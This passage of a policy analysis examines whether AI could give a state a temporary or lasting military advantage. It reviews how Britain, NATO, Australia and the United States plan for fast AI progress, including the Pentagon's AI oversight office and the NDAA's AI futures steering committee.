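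However, a three-month delay matters more when progress is faster. It equals six months of progress at the old rate if the pace has doubled, and two and a half years if the pace is ten times faster, which could matter a great deal in cyber warfare. Developers also publish less than they used to. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might help others move faster. Planners can't tell from measurements of public models how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

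Black (2026), a RAND researcher, argues in the chapter *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance depends on doctrine, culture and organisation as well as technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point when he told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. A programme that needs 12 years to deliver a weapon would waste most of a two-year lead in AI. Cyber weapons are the main exception, because they need no factory.

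Disarming a nuclear rival is extremely hard. If the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60%, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. A country with only one submarine on patrol would be far more exposed. RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, in "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" (2025), take seriously the possibility of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back in the same way. Even then, the leader would still face missiles that don't depend on the damaged networks.

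The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and still couldn't prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. That is some evidence against permanent dominance, although Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. An important difference, she notes, is that companies release powerful general-purpose models to the public, which nobody does with nuclear weapons. Public release makes dominance harder to sustain by helping rivals catch up, but a state could also keep its best model secret and improve it with little sign of activity outside the data centre.

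A temporary advantage is therefore much more plausible than a permanent one, and it could still decide a crisis. Belief in permanent dominance is also dangerous, whether or not it is true. Pruet and colleagues describe a state that is behind and must choose between waiting and attacking its rival's AI. If AI brings gradual benefits, an attack does the state more harm than good, but if the state expects a sudden and decisive defeat, it has a much stronger reason to strike first. Planners in the leading country should therefore protect their data centres and avoid boasting about dominance they may never achieve.

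### What governments have planned

Governments have mostly planned for AI that improves quickly and continuously. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set a target of signing contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. It also reserved at least 10% of the equipment budget for new technologies. These measures suit fast, steady progress, and they would also help in an abrupt change if officials could quickly redirect the 10%.

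In 2025, NATO's members agreed to aim to adopt new technology within 24 months. That is fast for an alliance but slow compared with AI progress. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time. NATO would therefore need to approve a system whose model it can replace, rather than a particular model. Pruet and colleagues note that NATO's long-range science forecasts include a warning that AI could make their predicted dates wrong, and think the uncertainty is too great for anyone to say by how much.

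Australia's 2026 strategy commits about A$425 billion to new capabilities by 2035–36 and, according to the Strategist, treats AI as a way to make the rest of the force more effective. Such a ten-year spending plan implicitly assumes fairly steady progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi proposes a separate fast route for buying software and models, with modular upgrades. She would also delay riskier uses of AI until the forces' data are in good order. Her most unusual proposal is a "slow mode" for crises, in which software that advises commanders would require stronger evidence and show its uncertainty. This would be an inexpensive safeguard against AI that gives wrong advice quickly.

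The American strategy assumes the fastest AI progress. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade", and he wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He expected a long race in which "speed wins", and told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. The 30-day rule is a good hedge if units can also return to an older model that worked better.

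Other parts of the strategy are closer to a bet. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, although the Pentagon needs some of them to find out whether AI helps and whether units can fight without it. The office overseeing responsible use of AI, which is supposed to catch mistakes, had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

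In November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name doesn't mark a technical milestone. Indicators are of little use if it is unclear who should act on them, and Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who was running Maven, the targeting software the military had relied on in Iran.

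Congress has ordered the Pentagon to consider more than one pace of AI progress. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires a committee under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must forecast AI over several time horizons, including AI that approaches or reaches artificial general intelligence, and assess what adversaries might do with it. It must also set measurable goals to guide budgets, and these would be a natural place to specify which indicators should trigger which decisions.

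The committee may have too little time and support to do this well. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. At the recent pace, AI time horizons grow by about two thirds in three months. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth stressing the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

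The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires on 31 December 2027, one day before the Pentagon must finish assessing the major AI systems it already uses.
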